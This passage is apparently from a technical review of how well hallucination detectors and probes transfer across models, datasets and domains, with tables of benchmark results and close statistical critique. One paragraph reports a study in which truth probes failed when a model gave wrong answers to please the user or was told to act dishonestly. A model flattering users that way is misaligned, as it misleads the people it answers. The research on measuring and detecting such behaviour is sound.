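Most of this drop comes from the lower prevalence of hallucinations. If the probe catches 80% of hallucinated responses in the full test set, its F1 of 0.763 implies a false-alarm rate of about 16%. At a prevalence of 10%, the same two rates would give an F1 of about 0.49. The rest of the drop could come from weaker ranking on these generators or from a threshold that no longer fits. The best F1 achievable at any threshold on each generator would separate these two causes, but the study reports that figure only for the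 whole test set.

Better ranking also doesn't guarantee better classification on the same data. On the full test set, the probe has a higher AUROC than LettuceDetect but a lower F1 (0.763 against 0.792). Changing the threshold would raise the probe's F1 by at most 0.006, which is too little to close the gap. AUROC also depends on how well a detector orders responses that no sensible threshold would flag.

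### From RAGTruth to HaluEval

Rathmayr and colleagues also ran the RAGTruth-trained probes on 30,000 samples from HaluEval, a benchmark whose hallucinated responses a language model wrote on request. They did no retraining. These are the ranges across the four observers:

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | not in RAGTruth | 0.682–0.804 |
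| Summarization | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |

For three of the four observers, the probe did better on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's. It probably didn't become better at checking answers. HaluEval's errors are injected and may be easier to detect, which could hide a real loss from the change of dataset.

The probe's scores fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summarization, even though summarization made up a third of its training data. They fell less on dialogue, where the drop might be explained by the task being new to the probe. Having trained on a task with the same name is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer.

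All of these are ranking scores. Rathmayr and colleagues warn that the default threshold fits HaluEval even less well than it fits the GPT responses, so anyone using the probe on new data would need some labelled examples to reset the threshold.

### A change of news outlet

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) built a probe on a separate model in *A Single Direction of Truth*, a year before Rathmayr and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier one. They used Gemma-2 models as observers. Like the Grounding Probe, their probe tests grounding. It applies logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of a text, usually a full stop, to predict whether the source supports the final sentence.

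One study used news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. A GPT-4.1 model replaced a sentence in each summary with either a supported sentence or one containing an invented detail. The probe had an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum. Its F1 dropped very little when it was trained on one set and tested on the other, while the F1 of a detector that measured word overlap with the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

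This is a narrow shift, because both sets contain English news and the same instructions produced the errors in both. A probe that had learned to recognise what GPT-4.1 writes when told to make something up would transfer just as well, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may have inflated their scores. They also built 2,000 short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact, for example by sending a man described as bald for a haircut. A probe trained and tested on these stories had an F1 of only 0.75.

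The probe may partly detect repetition. On a million passages of unrelated text, it scored repetitive passages lowest. When the researchers pushed a generator away from the hallucination direction, its hallucination rate fell to 0.35, but 84% of its summaries became repetitive. If the direction separates copying from novelty, it would transfer well between news corpora but poorly to contradictions that reuse the story's words.

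### New question sets and new domains

Most other transfer tests concern factuality, not grounding. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one example. Its probe measures how each layer changes the generator's hidden states, rather than reading the states themselves.

For each answer token at each layer, the method takes the 20 tokens that received the most attention and builds two distributions over them. One shows how the layer divided its attention among them, and the other shows how far the layer's update moved the answer token's hidden state towards each. A large divergence between the two suggests that the update came mainly from knowledge stored in the feedforward block. The method averages the divergence over the answer tokens to get one number per layer, and a small neural network turns these numbers into a score. Because the network has a few dozen inputs instead of thousands,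 it has less opportunity to learn the quirks of a dataset.

Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on each of four question-answering sets (HaluEval's questions, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA) and tested it on the others. On Gemma-2, the average drop in AUROC was 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for a probe trained to predict how much a generator's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Averaging the published scores gives a fall from 0.777 to 0.714 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.764 to 0.685 for Llama-3. They write that every score exceeds 0.6, but two of the Llama-3 probes scored 0.566 and 0.593 on TriviaQA.

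The four sets are also fairly similar, since all consist of short factual questions in English. For both Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, the probe trained on HotpotQA scored about as well on HaluEval as on HotpotQA.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested much larger changes. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feedforward neurons were enough to predict its wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. The method for finding them multiplies each neuron's activation by the size of its output weights, then trains a logistic regression on these products with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The neurons with nonzero coefficients are called "hallucination neurons".

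Vaddi and Vaddi tested classifiers within and across six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code security), using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the classifiers lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi report a loss of about 28%, which is the drop as a share of the full 0.783.

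Transfer between law and science worked better. Classifiers trained on law scored 0.698 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.722 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields involve structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these were the only two datasets with four- or five-way multiple-choice questions. Classifiers for code and moral judgement didn't transfer to each other, even though both datasets used yes-or-no questions. But the code classifiers averaged only 0.585 on code itself, so they had little to transfer.

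In a few cases the transferred classifier did much worse than chance, with a low of 0.210 from code to moral judgement in one model. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this to mean that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. It could also happen if a classifier had learned to detect which answer the model gave, and the model's errors were mostly "yes" in one dataset and mostly "no" in the other. The test with the 0.210 score had only 66 examples. In another model, the moral-judgement test had 26 examples, and a classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.876 on it, compared with 0.805 for the one trained on moral judgement.

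Finding a different set of neurons in each domain doesn't prove that each domain has its own mechanism. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, the two sets of neurons had an average overlap of 0.47, where 1 would mean identical sets. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

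### Why the results disagree

Performance mostly fell further when the change was larger. It barely fell when a new generator answered similar prompts under the same annotation rules, or when the text came from a new news outlet but contained the same kind of injected error. The ICR Probe's score dropped by 0.06 to 0.08 on a new set of factual questions, and the neuron classifiers' score dropped by 0.22 in a new domain, often with a new answer format. These comparisons involve different detectors, so they give only a rough order.

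What the training labels measure also affects transfer. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their observer probes on 100,000 or more question-answer pairs without source text, labelled by whether the answer matched a reference. On RAGTruth, these factuality probes had an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.723, far below probes trained on 15,090 grounding labels. The two sets also differed in layer, numerical precision and capacity control, but the factuality probes still scored 0.080 to 0.208 lower than grounding probes that also lacked capacity control. Much of the evidence about factuality probes may therefore have little bearing on grounding.

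The evidence is mixed for another possible explanation, that observers transfer better than generators. Both observer studies had good results, but the factuality-trained probes also used observers and did poorly, while the ICR Probe used the generator's activations and kept much of its performance. The closest to a direct comparison is on the 450 test responses by Llama 2 7B, where the Grounding Probe has an AUROC of 0.842 and the logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on the generator's own activations has 0.80. This small difference doesn't show that observers are better, because the Grounding Probe learned from all six generators and had a better recipe. A mismatch in numerical precision between training and use also lowered the Grounding Probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

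In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether more varied training data helps probes transfer. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Probes trained on six of the datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. A more complex classifier that could route each input to one of 16 smaller networks did no better.

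### Is there a shared truth direction?

A linear probe defines a direction in activation space. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a single transferable direction separates hallucinated from faithful text, while Azizian and colleagues argue that each task has its own. The main evidence for separate directions is that the cosine similarity between probes from different tasks was mostly below 0.5, and that probes restricted to few dimensions used almost entirely different ones for each task.

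"Orthogonal" is too strong a word here. In the 3,584-dimensional space of the paper's main model, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 could reflect substantial shared structure.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that general and task-specific directions coexist. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the others. They scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model gave a wrong answer to please the user or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all of these domains did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a shared direction,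 because training on one domain may fail to find it.

This conclusion is correct, but the joint probe is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it appears. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. The sum of several unrelated directions is also a single direction, and it can classify every task it was built from. The transfer between the five kinds of statement is better evidence, because those probes were tested on domains they weren't trained on. But all the statements were short claims, so the topic changed much more than the format.

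Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly ($R^2=0.98$, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). For two probes with weights $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$, it is

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}},$$

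where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. It ignores dimensions that barely vary and so cannot affect the verdicts. But this is also the formula for the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, as it was here, any probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too. The measure also requires that second probe, and therefore labels from the new domain, so it can't tell a user in advance whether a detector will work there.

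The dispute matters less for someone who has no labels from the new domain, because a shared direction is only useful if they can find it. Azizian and colleagues tested whether a cautious threshold could make up for the missing labels, aiming to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Default thresholds accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A method designed for multiple tasks cut the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of correct answers, compared with 52% for the default thresholds.

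## Benchmarks that pool many datasets and domains

Most of the transfer tests so far moved a detector between a few datasets. A pooled benchmark combines ten or more datasets in one format and tests every detector on all of them. This can show how much a detector's performance varies, if readers look at the separate scores as well as the average.

LLM-AggreFact (released with the *MiniCheck* verifier), RAGBench and HaluBench all came out in 2024. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) pools 18 datasets, and OpenHalDet (Li and colleagues) pools 17. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) moves from prose to source code and the output of developer tools. The table also lists RAGTruth and HaluEval, which several of the pools include, and benchmarks that each focus on one difficulty: longer passages (TRIVIA+), novels (LongNovel) or several languages (Mu-SHROOM,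 PsiloQA and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*).

| Benchmark | Tasks and domains | Typical source | Multi-hop content | Languages | Errors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Questions, news summaries, business descriptions | 800 tokens | Not separated | English | Natural | People |
| HaluEval | Questions, dialogue, summaries | Passages, news articles | HotpotQA questions | English | Mostly injected | Mostly from the injection |
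| LLM-AggreFact | 11 sets: summaries, search answers, Wikipedia claims | 100 to 1,800 words | Across nearby sentences | English | Natural | People |
| RAGBench | 12 question sets, including law, medicine and finance | Passages to whole contracts | HotpotQA questions | English | Natural | GPT-4 |
| HaluBench | 6 sets, including medicine and finance | Passages | Not separated | English | Mostly injected | Mostly from the injection |
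| HalluMix | 18 sets: entailment, questions, summaries | Single sentences to research papers | Not separated | English | Mostly constructed | From the original data and the construction |
| OpenHalDet | 17 sets: questions, summaries, maths, code, tool use | None, or a passage | HotpotQA questions | English, plus one multilingual set | Natural | GPT-4o-mini |
| Kovács and colleagues | Code, tool output, documents, RAGTruth, PsiloQA | Up to about 32,000 tokens | Across code files | English, plus PsiloQA's 14 | Mostly injected | Mostly from the injection |
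| TRIVIA+ | Questions | Longer than RAGTruth's | – | English | Natural | People |
| LongNovel | Summaries of novels | 16,000 to 100,000 tokens | – | – | – | – |
| Mu-SHROOM | Factual questions | None supplied | – | 14 | Natural | People |
| PsiloQA | Questions about Wikipedia | Wikipedia passages | – | 14 | Natural | GPT-4o |
| *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* | Questions about Wikipedia | Wikipedia text | – | Several, including Danish and Icelandic | Injected | From the injection |

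None of these benchmarks is designed to test multilingual detection on long sources or multi-hop claims. OpenHalDet's multi-hop questions are in English, and its multilingual questions come with short passages. The long inputs that Kovács and colleagues use are mostly code and English documents, and all their data in other languages comes from PsiloQA. A pooled benchmark can therefore cover two difficulties without including any example that combines them. Benchmarks not listed here may test these combinations.

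### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

Each example in LLM-AggreFact has a document, a claim (usually one sentence) and a label for whether the document supports the claim. The ten original datasets include summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, answers from AI search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite. Five of the ten had a grade for partial support, which the benchmark's builders counted as unsupported. They left out HaluEval because its errors are injected, and a set of generated biographies because its annotators could have checked facts in articles that the detector never receives. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* lists RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset, added later.

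A detector's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. Every dataset uses the same threshold, usually 0.5, so a detector loses accuracy if its output scores shift between datasets.

*MiniCheck*'s developers used none of the benchmark's data for training. They trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an older set of entailment problems written to fool models. Half of the synthetic examples pair Wikipedia claims with documents that GPT-4 wrote, some of which leave out one of the two sentences needed to support a fact. GPT-4 judged that 53% of the documents with a missing sentence still supported the claim, and the developers discarded those. For the other half, GPT-4 summarised a third of a news article in one sentence. The developers then deleted sentences one at a time from that part of the article to find which facts lost their support.

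At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the largest MiniCheck model (770 million parameters) averages 74.7 with the synthetic data and 59.9 without it. Tuning the threshold on each dataset's validation examples changes these averages to 75.1 and 69.1. So more than half of the synthetic data's benefit at the fixed threshold came from moving scores to the correct side of 0.5.

| Checker | Average | Worst dataset | Best dataset |
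|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, an earlier verifier | 70.4 | 52.4 (CNN summaries) | 85.3 (REVEAL) |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7 | 59.0 (ExpertQA) | 86.2 (REVEAL) |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 | 59.2 (ExpertQA) | 87.8 (REVEAL) |
| GauntletScore, on 11 datasets | 79.5 | 60.0 (ExpertQA) | 90.6 (REVEAL) |

MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 and cost $0.24 to run on the 13,000 test claims, compared with $107 for GPT-4. According to Bespoke Labs, its 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, later topped the leaderboard with 77.4. The company's method of curating the training data is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the data for overlap with the benchmark. The most recent figure, from November 2026, is the 79.5 that *GauntletScore* (2026) reports for its own system. The paper's title claims only to match the best published checkers, so the top score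 on the leaderboard is probably close to 79.5.

For every checker in the table, scores on the best and worst datasets differ by 27 to 33 points, much more than the checkers differ from one another. REVEAL consists of short reasoning steps paired with Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 words. ExpertQA has answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields, and detectors have made almost no progress on it: all 18 systems in the original comparison scored between 52 and 60, and *GauntletScore* still scores 60. Such different detectors may have stopped improving at the same level because some labels are wrong. An expert might, for instance, call a sentence supported because of background knowledge that the documents don't contain. It could also be that the claims are hard to check.

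### RAGBench and HaluBench

RAGBench contains about 100,000 examples from 12 question-answering datasets, which cover biomedical research, law, finance, customer support and general knowledge. Language models answered each question from the dataset's passages, and GPT-4 marked which sentences of the answer the passages support. The errors therefore occurred naturally, but some of GPT-4's labels may be wrong. A detector trained on RAGBench's training split has already seen material from all 12 datasets.

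The company Patronus AI released HaluBench with a detector called Lynx. The benchmark has about 15,000 examples from six sources, including RAGTruth and HaluEval. For most of the other sources, a model produced wrong answers by rewriting correct ones. Patronus trained Lynx on data from four of the six sources (RAGTruth, PubMedQA, CovidQA and DROP), so only part of HaluBench tests it on unfamiliar datasets.

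### HalluMix, and what happens as texts get longer

Emery and colleagues built HalluMix from entailment, summarization and question-answering data. In the entailment sets, a hypothesis counts as faithful if it follows from its premise and hallucinated if it contradicts the premise or doesn't follow from it. Summaries count as faithful to their own documents, and the researchers made hallucinated examples by pairing summaries with unrelated documents. For questions, they swapped in wrong answers, such as another number from the same passage. They then cut every source into chunks, shuffled the chunks and added ten irrelevant chunks to each faithful example. The benchmark has 6,500 examples, half of them hallucinated.

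Emery and colleagues all work for Quotient AI, whose product came first with an accuracy of 0.821. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Lynx tied for second at 0.808, meaning each classified about 85 fewer examples correctly. The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. Without the summaries, Lynx falls to fifth place.

The published average source lengths are 88 tokens for entailment, 167 for questions and 439 for summaries. An average of 439 tokens is too low for a group that includes whole research papers and government reports, so the published figures may be averages per chunk. The next table averages the published accuracies over the datasets in each group. Its last column covers only the three datasets with the longest documents (arXiv papers, PubMed papers and government reports).

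| Detector | Entailment | Questions | All summaries | Longest documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Azure Groundedness | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
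| Lynx 8B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Quotient's product and MiniCheck check one sentence at a time, and both get much worse on long documents. Lynx and HHEM, a small verifier from Vectara, read the source as one continuous text and get better on long documents. Azure's score is probably too high, because Azure couldn't process 304 of the longest examples.

The sentence-by-sentence detectors fail by raising false alarms. On government reports, MiniCheck's accuracy is 0.509. Since its recall on summaries is close to 1 and half of the examples are faithful, it must have flagged about 98% of the faithful summaries. Emery and colleagues suggest that sentences lose necessary context when they are checked outside their summary. MiniCheck's developers had tested that idea on LLM-AggreFact by having GPT-4 rewrite claims to stand alone. The rewriting changed up to 57% of the claims in a dataset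 but didn't improve accuracy. A simpler explanation is that false alarms accumulate in long responses. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of faithful sentences would flag at least one sentence in 98% of faithful 20-sentence summaries.

The high scores of Lynx and HHEM on long documents also come from an easy test. Its hallucinated summaries describe a different document altogether, so a detector can catch them from the wrong topic alone. Lynx's accuracy of 0.93 doesn't show that it would find one false number in an otherwise accurate summary of a long report.

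Only the faithful examples in HalluMix have the ten added chunks, so a detector trained on it could also learn a shortcut in the other direction, treating a source full of unrelated text as a sign of faithfulness. The detectors in the comparison had no chance to learn this.

### OpenHalDet

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues store each example in fields for the task type, the instruction, any context, the question, any answer options, and known correct and incorrect answers. The task type determines which fields go into the prompt. Four open models then generate new answers to all the prompts, so OpenHalDet uses RAGTruth's prompts but not its responses or their human labels. GPT-4o-mini compares each new answer with the known answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers drop the abstentions.

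OpenHalDet measures performance across many tasks, but not transfer between them. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so a supervised probe trains on examples from the same dataset it is tested on. Even with this advantage, scores vary widely between tasks. SAPLMA, the probe on the generator's hidden states, has an AUROC of 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls and 0.67 on its news summaries. MIND, another probe, ranges from 0.88 on Qwen3 14B's tool calls to 0.54 on its code.

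Changing the generator can affect a detector's performance as much as changing the task. On RAGTruth's prompts, a probe trained to predict how much a generator's answers vary in meaning has an AUROC of 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.51 for Llama 3.2 3B.

With Llama 3.2 3B as the generator, detectors that use only text average 0.661 over the whole benchmark, those that also use token probabilities average 0.665, and those that use internal activations average 0.659. The last group includes both MIND, at 0.755, and CCS, which looks for a consistent direction in pairs of hidden states, at 0.567. Its average is therefore a poor guide to its best detector and doesn't show that access to activations is useless. The main results also combine eight question-answering datasets into one score, so they don't show performance on multi-hop questions separately.

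None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main table is below 0.5, though many are close to it. A useless detector should score below 0.5 about half the time. This could be because the researchers reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC on the test labels fell below 0.5, which would make weak detectors look slightly better than chance.

### From prose to code and tool output

In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues released a benchmark that combines the existing RAGTruth and PsiloQA data with 74,285 new examples about code, tool output (such as test failures and search results), research papers, README files and Wikipedia pages. The code examples start from real bug reports on GitHub and the fixes the projects adopted. In about half of these examples, a language model proposed a small replacement, such as a plausible method name that doesn't exist. A program then made the replacement, so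 the exact position of each error is known.

A correct fix often calls functions defined in other files. The researchers added those definitions to the source because a detector couldn't otherwise distinguish real functions from invented ones. They also reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set, using a language model for the first pass, and kept 2,015. The test examples come from repositories that don't appear in the training data.

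Detectors trained on prose did badly on the code. LettuceDetect, the token classifier trained on RAGTruth, had a span-level F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.59 on RAGTruth. Only 11% of the text it marked was hallucinated. The best prompted judge reached an F1 of 0.22. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version caught every hallucinated answer, but only by flagging nearly all answers. HHEM, Lynx and IBM's Granite Guardian caught 73% to 90% of the hallucinated answers, but their precision implies that they also flagged 68% to 87% of the correct ones.

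This failure is hard to see in response-level F1. LettuceDetect scores 0.68 and the judges score up to 0.70, but flagging every response would score 0.67.

Part of the problem is that grounding means something different for code changes. A bug fix contains new code that isn't in the repository yet, so a judge that searches the source for each line will label correct new lines unsupported. Kovács and colleagues saw the judges do this. The right test is whether the change follows from the request and uses functions that exist. Explaining the task better in the prompt raised one judge's precision only from 0.11 to 0.13. LettuceDetect's input limit of 4,096 tokens may also have cut off evidence it needed.

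The researchers then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on all the training data. It accepts up to 32,768 tokens and lists the unsupported spans. The table compares its span-level F1 with that of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that they prompted without fine-tuning.

| Source | Test answers | Fine-tuned 2B detector | Prompted gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| README files | 641 | 0.866 | 0.666 |
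| Wikipedia pages | 1,388 | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| Research papers | 440 | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| PsiloQA | 2,897 | 0.732 | – |
| Tool output | 617 | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Code | 2,015 | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| RAGTruth | 2,700 | 0.574 | – |
| All | 10,698 | 0.689 | – |

More than half of the test answers come from RAGTruth and PsiloQA, so the headline score of 0.689 mostly reflects sources other than code. Kovács and colleagues call code the most difficult source, but the detector's F1 is lower on RAGTruth, where people marked naturally occurring errors. People mark span boundaries less consistently than a program does, which could explain some of the difference.

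The detector's lead on code, 0.60 against 0.17, probably overstates how much better it would do on real coding mistakes. The same model, given similar instructions, produced the errors in both the training and test sets. The fine-tuned detector was trained on thousands of errors in that style, while LettuceDetect was trained on none. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels come from injected errors, and they warn against using the benchmark to estimate how often models hallucinate in practice.

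### What an average over datasets hides

A small dataset can change which of two detectors scores higher on a pooled benchmark. In LLM-AggreFact, GPT-4 beats the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck by 0.6 points on average. This lead comes from WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims that contains 358 of the 12,949 test claims but has a tenth of the weight in the average. Without WiCE, MiniCheck would lead by 0.3 points.

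Balanced accuracy makes the problem worse for datasets with few errors, because half of the score depends on the unsupported claims, however few there are. The CNN summaries in LLM-AggreFact include only about 56 unsupported claims, so a detector's score on them has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone. The full system in *GauntletScore* averages 1.7 points higher than one of its two readers used alone and 2.2 points higher than the other. About half of each gain comes from the CNN summaries, and catching ten more of the 56 unsupported claims would be enough to produce that half.

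Weighting every claim equally would be no better, because the share of unsupported claims differs so much between datasets. It is 10% in the CNN summaries and 77% in REVEAL. Suppose a rule ignores the text and flags every claim from WiCE, REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, the three datasets where most claims are unsupported, and no others. If the benchmark pooled all claims before scoring, this rule would have a balanced accuracy of 0.71, about the same as AlignScore's average. The benchmark instead averages balanced accuracy over datasets, which gives the rule 0.50 and so protects against the shortcut that inflated pooled scores on RAGTruth.

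Precision on a balanced benchmark also overstates precision in everyday use. Quotient's product has a precision of 0.76 on HalluMix, but if only 10% of responses contained a hallucination, about one in four of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Labelling rules differ too. For example, HalluMix counts a true claim as hallucinated if the source omits it, while OpenHalDet can count the same claim as correct. A detector can therefore lose points because a rule is unfamiliar, and an average score doesn't separate those losses from real mistakes.

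The last problem is overlap with training data. Patronus trained Lynx on PubMedQA and DROP, among other datasets, which may be why it leads on both in HalluMix. Its accuracy on the PubMedQA examples is 0.93, and the next best detector's is 0.67. Emery and colleagues suspect similar overlap for detectors that do well on SNLI and SQuAD, two very widely used datasets. But overlap doesn't always help. Some of MiniCheck's training claims come from the same collection as WiCE, yet its score on WiCE rose from 72.2 to 75.5 when the developers removed the training examples built from Wikipedia claims.

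The benchmarks also overlap with one another. News summaries from XSum are in three of them, and RAGTruth's prompts or responses are in LLM-AggreFact, HaluBench, OpenHalDet and the benchmark by Kovács and colleagues. A detector trained on RAGTruth has an advantage on those four, so good results on several pooled benchmarks don't independently confirm that it generalises.

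## TRIVIA+: natural errors, human labels and longer passages

Most of the pooled benchmarks take their labels from the procedure that injected the errors, or from a language model. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to combine natural errors, human labels and longer sources, and presented it at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It has 3,224 answers to questions, each with a source text. Annotators judged that 1,123 of the answers (35%) contain a hallucination.

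### Building the benchmark

The questions and sources come from five existing datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO (web searches), CovidQA (medical documents) and DROP (paragraphs with questions that require counting or arithmetic). Three models answered the questions: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model with over 150 billion parameters, which the researchers can't name for legal reasons.

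To get more hallucinations for the same annotation effort, Chen and colleagues kept answers that shared few words with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below 0.1). In the main text, they describe filtering the commercial model's answers and then giving the same questions to the other two models. But in the appendix, they describe filtering every model's answers, which would explain why Mixtral contributed 1,686 answers and Gemma only 532.

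Low overlap was a weak sign of hallucination. Only 18% of the commercial model's low-overlap answers contained a hallucination, compared with 41% of Gemma's and 43% of Mixtral's. A long, correct answer also has little overlap with a two-word reference. The filter may have removed subtle errors too, such as an answer that repeats the reference but changes one number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that detectors' AUROC differs by only about 0.05 between answers with almost no overlap and those with slightly more. Both groups are below the 0.1 cutoff, so this comparison can't show how detectors would do on the answers the filter removed.

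Eighteen annotators fluent in English labelled the answers sentence by sentence. For the first third of the data, two people initially labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two did, for a maximum of six labels. The researchers then dropped the least reliable annotators, using a statistical model that estimates each person's error rate from their agreement with the others. Three people labelled each of the remaining answers.

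The sources in TRIVIA+ have a median length of 2,800 characters (roughly 700 tokens, at about four characters per token), a mean of 9,300 (roughly 2,300 tokens) and a maximum of 94,000 (roughly 23,500 tokens). The median is as long as the longest source in RAGTruth's question-answering data. But about 70% of the answers have a source of 5,000 characters or fewer (around two pages), so TRIVIA+ mostly tests medium-length passages.

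### How high a perfect detector could score

After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If three annotators each have an accuracy of $p=0.77$ and make independent errors on a yes-or-no label, their majority vote is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.87.$$

A perfect detector would then have an accuracy of 0.87 against these labels, and a lower F1. If 13% of labels are wrong in each direction and 35% of answers are labeled as containing a hallucination, only about 29% of all answers truly contain one. A detector that flagged exactly those answers would have a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.79. The best F1 that Chen and colleagues report on TRIVIA+ is 0.694, so the largest possible improvement may be closer to 0.1 than to the 0.3 that would be possible if a perfect detector scored 1.

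This estimate is rough. Independent annotators who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time, so the real annotators probably shared some mistakes, which lowers the ceiling. Dropping the weakest annotators raises the ceiling. The strict rule for combining sentence labels also affects the estimate, because one wrong sentence label can flip the label of a whole answer.

### How HaluEval's errors came about

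The study's main comparison is with HaluEval, whose hallucinations are injected. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) started with 10,000 HotpotQA questions, 10,000 dialogues and 10,000 news articles with summaries. For each question, they gave ChatGPT the passage and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. The instructions listed ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the passage or misunderstanding the question, and gave examples. In one, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70".

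ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, one after reading the full instructions at once and one after learning them in steps, and then picked the more convincing one. The right answers came from the original datasets, so ChatGPT wrote only the hallucinated answers. The instructions also allowed the wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is a single word such as "Conservative".

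HaluEval also has human labels for 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, 977 of which contain a hallucination. Chen and colleagues used only the injected errors in the question-answering part.

Li, Cheng and colleagues considered the injected errors difficult to detect. ChatGPT classified the answers to HotpotQA questions with 62.6% accuracy without the passage and 76.8% when given retrieved knowledge.

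### Injected and natural errors compared

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately on each dataset's training data, so none of its scores measures transfer to an unfamiliar dataset. They also tested a prompted judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two versions of SelfCheckGPT. The RAGTruth scores cover only question answering.

| Detector | HaluEval: F1 | AUROC | RAGTruth: F1 | AUROC | TRIVIA+: F1 | AUROC |
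|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.663 | 0.777 |
| Prompted judge | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.906 | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.675 | 0.795 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.342 | 0.584 | 0.614 | 0.729 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

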